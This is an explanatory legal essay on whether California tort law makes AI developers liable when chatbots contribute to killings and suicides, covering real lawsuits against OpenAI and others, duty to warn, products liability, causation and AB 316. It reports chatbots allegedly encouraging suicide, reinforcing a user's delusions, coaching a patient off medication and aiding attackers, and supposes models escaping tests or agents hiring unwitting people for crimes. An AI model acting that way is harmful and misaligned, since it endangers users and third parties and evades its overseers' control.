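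The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, allege less knowledge on OpenAI's part. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. In late November, OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the amended complaints too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). California's rules on special relationships don't bind that court.

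| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida State | Doe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI knew beforehand | Staff had reviewed a flagged account | Nothing that revealed the plan, it says | It had flagged the account, and the alleged victim later complained |
| What it did | Closed the account, but didn't call the police | Did not warn anyone | Closed the account, then restored it |
| Best argument for the plaintiff | ChatGPT's replies made the danger worse | ChatGPT's replies helped the gunman | OpenAI gave access back to a user it had banned |
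| Main difficulty | No established special relationship | Little or no warning | Proving what the logs contain |

### Which country's court, and which country's law?

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in Canada. In September it relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case if a court in another country would be much more suitable. The judge asks whether the foreign court could provide a remedy, then weighs factors such as where the evidence is and each place's interest in the dispute.

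*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company argued the case involves British Columbia's police, schools, mental health services and gun laws, and that most witnesses are there. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The province adds that the most important evidence, the chat logs and internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026). Both sides are right about their own witnesses. California looks more suitable if the trial is mainly about what OpenAI knew and decided, and British Columbia does if it is mainly about what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them.

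The families told the court that some of them might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules. Lee confirms that the province's Family Compensation Act sharply limits claims for the death of a child. Under the US Supreme Court's *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), less generous foreign law normally carries little weight unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to no remedy. Parents who could recover only funeral costs might meet that standard, but injured survivors would have a harder time.

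OpenAI has argued for the other country when it suited the company. In an Ontario copyright case, OpenAI said the United States was the better forum and lost on appeal (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, *Goliath v. Goliath*, 2026). The positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because the facts are very different.

Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee that California law applied. A federal court there would normally use California's method to choose the law. The judge checks whether the two laws differ, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own, and which place's interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The answer can vary by issue, so the judge could use one country's law for the duty and the other's for damages.

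An older case helps the families on damages. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on compensation when a Mexican family sued Californians, because Mexico had no interest in protecting California defendants from Mexican residents. The death in that case happened in California, however, so it is an imperfect precedent. Even if British Columbia law governed the question of duty, it might not help OpenAI much. Lee says no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company must warn about a user it has identified as a threat.

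Corley has scheduled the hearing on the forum motion for December 17. As of December 5, she had not ruled on the motion or on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

### Would a duty to warn reward companies for not looking?

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from OpenAI's detection system and human reviewers. A competitor that never looked at its users' conversations would have had no flagged account and no alleged warnings from staff. If a duty begins only when a company knows about a threat, a company can avoid that duty most easily by not looking for threats.

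This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to a duty that depends on knowledge. Under the ordinary duty of care, selling access to a dangerous model without any screening may itself be careless. Courts could also follow *Tarasoff* and ask what a company should have known. Companies would then no longer benefit from ignorance, but they would be pushed to read much more of what users write.

O'Leary says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, and at that scale even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning serious violence, and an automated system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

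| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | About 500 million |
| Flagged by the system | 495 | About 500,000 |
| Reported to police after human review | About 445 | About 5,000 |

The last row assumes that reviewers correctly report 90% of the dangerous users who reach them and wrongly report 1% of the harmless ones. Even then, only about one report in twelve concerns a real threat. The other 5,000 or so reports might concern novelists and people in a crisis who would never hurt anyone, and armed police would go to some of their homes. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much worse.

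People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Justice Clark raised a similar objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, leaving the public less safe. The objection is weaker for chatbots if, as the plaintiffs allege, they encourage violence instead of treating it.

A narrower duty would apply only after trained reviewers had concluded that a user posed a credible threat to life. The loss of privacy would be smaller, since an employee would already have read the messages, and a phone call takes little effort. California already imposes a similar duty on bars and restaurants. In *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), a bar that knew of an imminent assault had to take simple steps to protect its customer. However, the bar already had a special relationship with the victim, and the Tumbler Ridge families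 have no such relationship with the developer.

The narrower duty would still make human review legally risky, so some companies might do less of it. Lee prefers a statute requiring companies to report such threats. To remove the incentive to avoid review, the statute would also have to require some screening, and legislators would need to decide how much error and surveillance to accept.

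## Can a developer be liable without having been careless?

A negligence claim fails if the developer took reasonable care, however many people died. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, and California has two forms that might apply to an AI model, one for defective products and one for abnormally dangerous activities. Judges developed both long before anyone sold access to an AI model, so the 60 families in the invented case would have to persuade a court that at least one applies.

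### From a power tool to a general rule

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it puts a product on the market, knowing that buyers will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Strict liability applies even if the manufacturer was not careless. William Greenman was using a combination power tool, a gift from his wife, as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and injured him, which his experts blamed on inadequate screws.

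Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the opinion, had argued for such a rule since a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. One of his reasons, which Ramakrishnan quotes, was that injured people know far less than the manufacturer about how it makes its products and so can't easily identify what went wrong. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would have the same problem.

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the court extended the rule to bystanders, who have no chance to choose or inspect the product that injures them. The families could therefore sue even though none of the victims had used the chatbot.

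Strict product liability applies only if the product has a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, such as a cracked brake pipe in one car. A design defect affects every unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger that the maker knew of or could have known of. A failure-to-warn claim would do little for the 60 families, since a warning would hardly have deterred a user who wanted to kill people. The families would mostly have to argue that the model's design was defective.

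### Two tests for a defective design

The leading case on design defects is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a loader became unstable on sloping ground at a building site. The operator scrambled off and was hit by falling lumber. The California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

- Consumer expectations: the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
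- Risk against benefit: the plaintiff shows that the design helped to cause the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. The jury can consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can judge a product's design from everyday experience, as with a car that explodes while waiting at a traffic light. In a collision, a wheel of the plaintiff's Camaro broke loose and the car's floor crushed her ankles. The court said ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel assembly should behave in that sort of crash, so the jury needed experts and should have used the risk-benefit test.

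The risk-benefit test looks a lot like the Hand formula. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a guide for judges, moved design-defect law closer to negligence nationally. California has kept the *Barker* tests, which still differ from negligence in two ways that could matter to the families.

The first is the burden of proof. Suppose the experts disagree about whether the missing $20 million detection system would have saved $22.5 million in expected losses or only $18 million. If the jurors find both experts equally convincing, the families lose in negligence because they haven't shown that the developer was careless, but they win under the risk-benefit test because the developer hasn't shown that its design was worth the danger. The *Barker* court shifted the burden partly because manufacturers hold most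 of the technical evidence, as AI developers certainly do.

Under *Barker*, the jury can also judge the design with hindsight. Negligence depends on what the developer should have known when it released the model, but a jury applying *Barker* could also consider a danger that emerged later, such as a way around the safeguards that no tester had thought of. This is the clearest case in which a careful developer could still be liable.

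### Applying the tests to a chatbot

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, rely on the consumer expectations test in their suit against OpenAI. The test suits their allegations well because most people expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide, and jurors don't need an engineer's testimony to know that.

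The invented attack is harder to fit into this test, because the chatbot gave its user, the attacker, the help he wanted. The families could answer that ordinary people also expect a chatbot not to help kill strangers, and they might persuade the judge if the attacker openly asked how to do that. But if he hid his purpose behind weeks of ordinary chemistry questions, few consumers would know how reliably a safeguard should catch that, so under *Soule* the judge would probably insist on the risk-benefit test. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that products liability could lead juries to focus on consumers' interests and give too little weight to other people's.

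OpenAI answered the Raine case by arguing that the boy misused ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse alone doesn't defeat a design claim, because manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Developers who publish reports about the risk of biological attacks will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

For the risk-benefit test, the families would want evidence that a safer design was feasible. That evidence might come from safeguards the developer already uses for other requests, as in a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the allegation that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine. Under OpenAI's published rules for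 its models, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the rules on medical advice have less force. Wan's parents argue that the company therefore knew how to build the guardrail their daughter needed.

A developer that protected copyright more firmly than it blocked help with weapons would face the same argument, and the difference would look bad to a jury. But a firm written rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The developer could also argue that refusing too often has drawbacks, since patients have good reasons to ask about their medicines and researchers have good reasons to ask about viruses.

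The gap between a model's written rules and its behaviour might support a claim of a manufacturing defect, which *Barker* defined partly as a departure from the manufacturer's intended result. If the developer's rules forbid the model from helping with a chemical weapon and it does so anyway, it has arguably departed from that result. Such a claim would be powerful because the jury would not weigh any benefits of the design. But every copy of the model has the same flaw, which makes it look like a design problem. A judge may also hesitate to treat every mistake a model makes as a manufacturing defect.

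### Is a model a product or a service?

If a model is a service, the families can't use any of these tests and have to prove negligence. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). The Tumbler Ridge families allege that it is one, and that it was defective because it didn't challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026).

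The standard example of a product is a physical object that a company sells in many identical copies. A service is more like a lawyer's advice to a particular client. A chatbot has features of both, since all users of one version share the same weights, but each gets different answers and none receives a physical object. Courts have usually treated software as a service, but Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly settled the matter.

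Older cases show that a product need not be a solid object and that its contents can matter. California's Court of Appeal has treated electricity as a product once it reaches the customer. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), it applied strict liability to a mass-produced flight chart that left out a hill. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court compared a flight chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

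The families would do better to base their claim on the lack of a system for detecting dangerous users than on the chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison. The explanation looks rather like a page of a book, whereas the missing system looks more like a missing part in a machine.

That distinction was important in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and she sued in a federal court in Florida. The judge let her strict liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

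Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, reads the order more narrowly, as leaving the product question open. The quoted passage is hard to reconcile with that reading, but the judge was only deciding whether the suit could continue on the facts alleged. The parties then settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind judges in California.

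California trial judges have disagreed about whether product liability claims against technology companies can proceed. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims against the social media companies but allowed a negligence claim to proceed. A few weeks later, in a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (Rulings.law, 2023), a San Diego judge found the plaintiffs' allegation that Uber's app was a product sufficient for their strict liability claim to proceed. The judge added that a written trial court ruling has no value as precedent, which also applies to Kuhl's ruling.

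The social media litigation continued after the products claims failed, and in March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). The trial judge upheld the verdict on June 9. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. The 60 families could likewise put a chatbot's design before a jury without proving that the chatbot is a product, but they would have to prove carelessness. *The platform is the product* still argues that California should extend products liability to such features.

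### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

A group of lawsuits may make the answer clearer for chatbots. In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI. Despite the title, the order was procedural and did not decide that ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to the order. The motion described eight of the suits, five of them over deaths, including those of Raine and a 17-year-old.

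By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation was still going on when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1, 2026.

Most of the suits are about harm to the user, but one concerns the killing of someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleged that ChatGPT was a defective product that had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, and both suits include strict liability claims (Daily Journal, 2026).

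OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit over Soelberg's death because of the state case. Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning, as quoted by Legal Newsline, that whether the model encouraged violence against others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. By the same logic, a verdict that ChatGPT's design was defective for suicidal users would not establish that it was defective for would-be mass murderers.

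In the invented case, a California trial judge would probably let a products claim proceed if the families focused on the missing detection system. An appeal court would then be about equally likely to accept or reject the view that the model is a product. The flight chart precedent and the Florida ruling support the families, while the usual treatment of software and Kuhl's decision support the developer. If the families won, their main gain would be the shift in the burden of proof.

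### What products liability leaves out

*Greenman* applies to articles that a company places on the market, so it fits poorly with stolen weights and internal use, including a model's escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Ramakrishnan thinks it would also fail to cover many open-weight releases, because the developer may not have sold anything.

Strict product liability also does not cover some careless sales. Suppose a developer sells a model designed for professional virus research to a customer who is obviously planning an attack. The model has no defect, and the developer's mistake was selling it to that person. Negligence law can address that mistake because it examines the company's conduct as well as the finished product.

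### Abnormally dangerous activities

The other doctrine, liability for ultrahazardous activities, doesn't require a product or a sale. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), a pest-control operator released cyanide gas to kill vermin under a restaurant in Sacramento. The gas leaked into a pharmacy next door, and an employee opening the shop the next morning fell unconscious. The California Supreme Court held the operator liable regardless of how careful he had been. It called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involves a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care cannot remove and is not a matter of common usage.

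Courts now usually consider six factors from a 1977 Restatement. The judge applies them, not the jury, and no single factor is decisive.

| Factor | Training and internal use | Selling access |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Low for most training; higher when a powerful model can reach the internet | Disputed, with no publicly known successful biological attack so far |
| Great harm if things go wrong | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models |
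| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Good isolation and security should remove much of it | Safeguards help, but some users get round them |
| Not a matter of common usage | Very few companies train such models | Few companies sell them, but hundreds of millions of people use them |
| Unsuitable place | Matters little, since the harm can spread online | Matters little |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to show, given the possible benefits of research | Harder still, because customers already use the models for useful work |

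The families would find it hard to square the third factor with their negligence claim, which depends on showing that a $20 million system would have cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. That suggests care works quite well, but for strict liability they would have to emphasise the remaining 0.5%. They can argue both in the alternative, and a one-in-200 chance of killing 60 people is not trivial.

*Luthringer* helps plaintiffs more on common usage. Many people have cockroaches, but the court considered how few fumigate with cyanide. A judge could likewise consider how few companies train frontier models, rather than how many customers use them. The developer would reply with the 2010 Restatement, which treats supplying electricity as common usage because almost everybody relies on it, even though few companies supply it.

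The biggest obstacle is that the attacker chose to kill. Under the 2010 version, a highly significant risk must remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that assumption excludes a deliberate attack. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The operator in *Luthringer*, by contrast, had released the gas himself.

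With a closed model, the families have an answer to this. A gun maker's part ends when it sells the gun, but an AI company runs the model on computers it controls each time the attacker asks a question, so it is arguably still carrying on the activity. That also makes the model look more like a service, though, which would weaken the families' product liability claim.

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would cover abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help, but not generally useful ones, such as sending emails efficiently. He thinks even this version faces serious difficulties under existing law. Legal scholars Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have defended wider strict liability for AI, but mainly as a proposal for what courts or legislators should do.

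A California court would therefore probably reject this claim in the invented case. The doctrine fits an accident during testing much better, because no criminal's act comes between the test and the harm. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), the Court of Appeal applied it to a company whose test of a rocket motor shook the ground and damaged a neighbour's property. If a developer tested a powerful hacking model and it escaped and shut down a hospital, the victims could argue that the company had likewise harmed them by running a dangerous experiment. They would still have to persuade the judge that better isolation could not have removed the risk.

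## Is the developer still liable when a criminal, or the AI itself, does the harm?

The developer is liable to the 60 families only if its carelessness or a defect in its product caused the deaths. The attacker caused them, but a death can have several causes, and more than one person can be liable for it.

California courts look at causation in two steps, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), a dispute over lawyers' work on a business deal. The first is factual cause, which depends on what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly and is usually a question for the jury. The second is legal cause, a policy limit on liability that courts apply because every event has causes going back indefinitely. A defendant may avoid liability, for example, if a later act by someone else was too extraordinary to expect.

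The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a factual cause as a "substantial factor" in the harm. Even a very minor contribution counts as substantial if it made a difference. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

"Conduct" here means the careless act, not everything the company did. The jury therefore compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care, rather than if the model had never existed. If the developer's only mistake was to skip a safety test, the families must show that the test would probably have led the developer to change the model or hold it back.

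### Would the attacker have succeeded anyway?

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success without the model and a 25% chance with it. If 100 such people used the model, 25 would succeed, and 10 of those would have succeeded anyway. The other 15, or 60% of the successful attackers, would have failed without the model. So if an attack succeeds, the model probably made the difference.

| Chance without the model | Chance with it | Successful attacks that needed the model | More likely than not? |
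|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 out of 25 (60%) | Yes |
| 10% | 15% | 5 out of 15 (33%) | No |
| 1% | 3% | 2 out of 3 (67%) | Yes |
| 40% | 70% | 30 out of 70 (43%) | No |

The model has to more than double the attacker's chance. If it exactly doubles that chance, the probabilities are even, and the judge must rule for the defendant. Oddly, the developer pays nothing in the last row, where the model adds 30 percentage points, but could owe full damages in the third row, where it adds only two.

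The table assumes that the attacker would have tried without the model. If the chatbot talked him into it, the chance of an attack without the model was close to zero, and the families' case is much easier. The table also assumes that the attack would have been just as deadly. If he would have killed only 20 of the 60 victims without the model, and nobody can tell which 20, each family could argue that its relative would have had a 67% chance of surviving, and all 60 families might win. If he would have killed 40, that chance falls to 33%, and all 60 might lose.

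In the invented case, the developer was allegedly careless in leaving out the $20 million detection system. In the larger-risk version, the system would have cut the chance of an attack with the model from 2% to 0.5%, preventing three quarters of such attacks. In the smaller-risk version, it would have prevented exactly half, which isn't enough.

But an attacker who loses access to the model may carry on without it. If there was a 75% chance that the system would have stopped him from using the model, and a 60% chance that he would have failed without it, the chance that the system would have saved the victims is only 45% (0.75 × 0.60, if the two are independent). The families could persuade the jury that each point is more likely than not and still lose, because the combined chance is below 50%.

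No real trial will have figures this neat. Some danger evaluations compare people using a model with people using ordinary internet searches, which gives a rough average of how much the model helps. The attacker's own conversations would be more useful to the jury. They might show that he had been stuck for months until the chatbot solved his problem, or that he already had a finished plan and asked it to tidy up the wording.

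The plaintiff in the California Supreme Court case *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) lacked this kind of evidence. She was a delivery worker whom several men assaulted at an apartment complex, and her expert testified that better security would probably have prevented the attack. The court narrowly ruled against her because nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been residents a guard would have let in. The 60 families at least know who the attacker was, and if the model was closed, they can probably get the logs.

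Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI, argues that too many negligence claims will fail because plaintiffs must link the harm to a particular careless omission, and nobody can trace how a skipped test led to a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. One of his examples is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's failure to provide one had left the family without evidence. A developer that carelessly failed to keep logs might face the same argument.

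Ramakrishnan is right that judges have this flexibility, but *Saelzler* shows that plaintiffs can't rely on it. The families' best chance of lenient treatment would be a document like the memo in which the safety team recommended the detection system and a manager rejected it.

### What if several models could have helped?

Attackers can use more than one model, and the evidence may not show which one contributed to the harm. California courts have eased the burden of proof in three well-known situations.

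In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose pellet it was. The California Supreme Court held that each hunter was liable unless he could show that the shot was not his.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage and that allegedly caused cancer in their daughters. Around 200 companies had made it, and decades later the daughters couldn't identify which one had made the pills their mothers took. The court let a plaintiff sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills.

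*Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) dealt with workers who had breathed asbestos from many products, and medical science can't identify the fibres that started a cancer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), the resulting jury instruction, lets a plaintiff prove causation with expert evidence that exposure to the defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to the risk of cancer.

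These rules fit some AI cases better than others.

| What the attacker did | Likely approach |
|---|---|
| Got enough help from each of two models to carry out the attack | Both can be causes, because the "would it have happened anyway?" test doesn't apply to two sufficient causes operating together |
| Got one vital answer, but nobody can tell from which of two models | *Summers* could make each developer prove that its model did not supply it, if both were careless |
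| Used one model, but could have switched to a rival's | The developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway |
| Used a model that nobody can identify | *Sindell* is a possible argument, but a weak one |

*Summers* assumes that one of the careless defendants caused the injury, so it doesn't help a plaintiff if the attacker might have succeeded without a model. *Sindell* depended on the pills being interchangeable, whereas models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Market share would also be a poor guide to which model was used, since an attacker has a reason to choose the least protected model rather than the most popular one.

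*Rutherford* looks more promising where an attacker gathered small pieces of help from several models. But the court wrote its rule for a disease whose origin science cannot trace, and a worker must still prove exposure to the defendant's product. In a closed-model case, the logs may identify each answer, so a judge may see no need for a special rule. Families need such a rule most when there are no logs, but they may then be unable to prove even that the attacker used the defendant's model.

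The argument that the attacker would have switched to a rival model is the most troubling of these. If five developers each carelessly offer the same dangerous help, each can point to the other four. The exception for two sufficient causes doesn't clearly apply, because the other models played no part in the attack. A judge might still reject the argument, since accepting it could leave nobody but the attacker liable. The families could also rebut it if the rivals had working safeguards, or if finding another model would have delayed the attacker long enough for the police to catch him.

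### When does a crime relieve the developer of liability?

A factual cause of harm may still be too remote to be its legal cause. Severson describes a case in which an old tyre burst in 2004 and the crash left a man dependent on a mobility scooter. In 2011 a driver hit and killed him on a pedestrian crossing. Without the first accident he might not have been on the scooter, but the court held that the failure to warn about old tyres was not the legal cause of his death.

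A later act that cuts off liability in this way is called a superseding cause. In *Jackson v. Ryder Truck Rental* (1993), which the legal research service Alexi quotes, the test was whether the act was "highly unusual or extraordinary" and so not foreseeable. A crime does not automatically meet that test. If the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of a particular crime, that crime does not cut off the defendant's liability.

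In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the radio contest case discussed under the duty of care, teenagers were racing to reach the station's travelling disc jockey when one forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station argued that the teenagers were to blame. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving by contestants was the very danger its broadcasts had created.

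Courts have also applied the idea in *Weirum*, a case about bad driving, to deliberate killings. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that an organisation storing anthrax had to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Stolen model weights are a close parallel if the model can help someone make such a weapon.

Developers can cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California case, in their defense. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple had designed a feature to lock the app while someone was driving but left it out. The Court of Appeal dismissed the suit before trial, finding no duty and too weak a connection between the phone's design and the crash. The 60 families' case also involves a missing safeguard and a user's wrongdoing.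 They would answer that Apple's app only distracted the driver, whereas the chatbot helped the attacker with the killing itself.

### Users who get round the safeguards

A developer will have a better argument if the attacker deliberately defeated the model's safeguards. In *Meyering v. General Motors* (1990), boys behaving recklessly injured a man in a car with an allegedly defective sunroof. The Court of Appeal refused to treat their conduct as a superseding cause as a matter of law. It noted, in a passage that Alexi quotes, that the boys had not known about the sunroof and exploited it. A user who deliberately defeats a chatbot's safeguards has looked for a weakness and exploited it.

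Safeguards against weapons requests are meant to stop people who want to make weapons, and a developer can expect those people to try to get around them. Developers hire testers to try to bypass the safeguards before release. If a user succeeds with a method that the testers had already reported, the developer can hardly call the bypass extraordinary.

The developer has a stronger argument for superseding cause if the user spent months finding a weakness that no competent tester would have found. But then the developer probably wasn't careless, so it may not need that argument. The argument matters more under strict product liability, where the families could win without proving carelessness and the developer would have to rely on causation.

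### The gun maker's case

On July 1, 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in an office building at 101 California Street in San Francisco, then killed himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 assault pistols made by Navegar, a Miami company. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Navegar for negligence, arguing that it should not have sold the general public a gun so well suited to killing large numbers of people.

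In *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled 5–1 against the plaintiffs. It based its decision on section 1714.4 of the Civil Code, a 1983 statute that barred anyone from proving a gun defective by arguing that its dangers outweighed its benefits. The plaintiffs said their claim was about careless selling, not a defect. The majority saw no real difference, because a jury would have to weigh the gun's dangers against its benefits either way.

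The court also found no evidence that Navegar's advertising had influenced Ferri. The police didn't recall finding any of the company's magazine advertisements in his flat, and he hadn't asked for the gun by name. He could have learned about such weapons from many other sources. Justice Werdegar, dissenting, would have sent the case to a jury. She thought Navegar's own conduct had increased the danger, so the plaintiffs didn't have to show a special relationship. She also thought a foreseeable crime did not necessarily relieve the company of liability.

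The legislature repealed section 1714.4 in 2002 and added a sentence to section 1714 confirming that gun companies owe ordinary care. (Congress gave the industry separate protection in 2005.) Section 1714.4 had covered only guns and ammunition, so *Merrill* does not bar a claim against an AI developer.

Parts of *Merrill* still matter. In *Gilead*, the California Supreme Court cited it for the rule that a negligence claim over a product requires a defect. A developer could use that rule to argue that families who say it should never have sold the model to the public are really challenging the model's design. *Merrill*'s discussion of advertising could help either side. A developer whose chatbot repeated widely available facts will compare them to Navegar's advertisements, but the families may have a record of what the attacker read and what he did next, which the plaintiffs in *Merrill* never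 had.

### AB 316 and blaming the machine

Section 1714.4 protected one industry from one kind of claim, whereas AB 316, which came into force on January 1, 2026, takes an argument away from defendants. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, if a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

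The statute applies regardless of company size or number of victims, and its definition of AI covers far more than chatbots. In the hypothetical case, it would apply to the developer, the deployer and the attacker. It less clearly covers a website that only stores weights for download, because the website has arguably not developed, modified or used the model.

Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could still argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, that nobody could have foreseen this use of the model, or that the deployer had weakened the safeguards. The bill did not originally mention these defences. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might read it as excluding all such evidence. The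 final version removes most of that concern.

In the best-known attempt to blame the AI itself, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this defense in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said AB 316 removes a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed. Ramakrishnan likewise found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions, and AB 316 still lets them make that argument.

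AB 316 could matter more as AI agents carry out long tasks and make more decisions without a person's approval. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that receives a lawful goal and then commits a crime by hiring people who don't know what they are helping with. Krook writes mainly about criminal law and worries about a "responsibility gap" in which no human is to blame. In a California civil suit, a developer might have argued that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, as a stranger's extraordinary crime can be, but AB 316 appears to rule out that argument.

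The defense that AB 316 bans can closely resemble the ones it permits. Suppose a model escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital. The developer can't argue that the model attacked the hospital on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape from that test. The same engineer might give the same evidence for both arguments. AB 316 doesn't restrict the foreseeability argument, but that argument has been weak since the Hugging Face break-in.

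AB 316 will therefore probably change the outcome of few cases. It may stop a jury from blaming the model, but it would do almost nothing for the 60 families, because the developer in their case would blame the attacker.

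## How is the loss divided between developers, deployers and users?

Even if blaming the attacker does not free the developer from liability, it can reduce what the developer pays, because a California jury divides the fault for an injury among everyone who contributed to it. In the invented case, suppose the jury assigns 50% to the attacker, 30% to the developer for leaving out the detection system, and 20% to the deployer for missing warning signs in the conversations.

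Before 1986, these percentages would have made little difference to the families. Any company whose carelessness helped cause the deaths would have owed all the damages and borne the risk that the others couldn't pay. Voters changed this with Proposition 51, which added section 1431.2 to the California Civil Code. Each careless defendant still owes all the economic damages, but only its own percentage of the non-economic damages.

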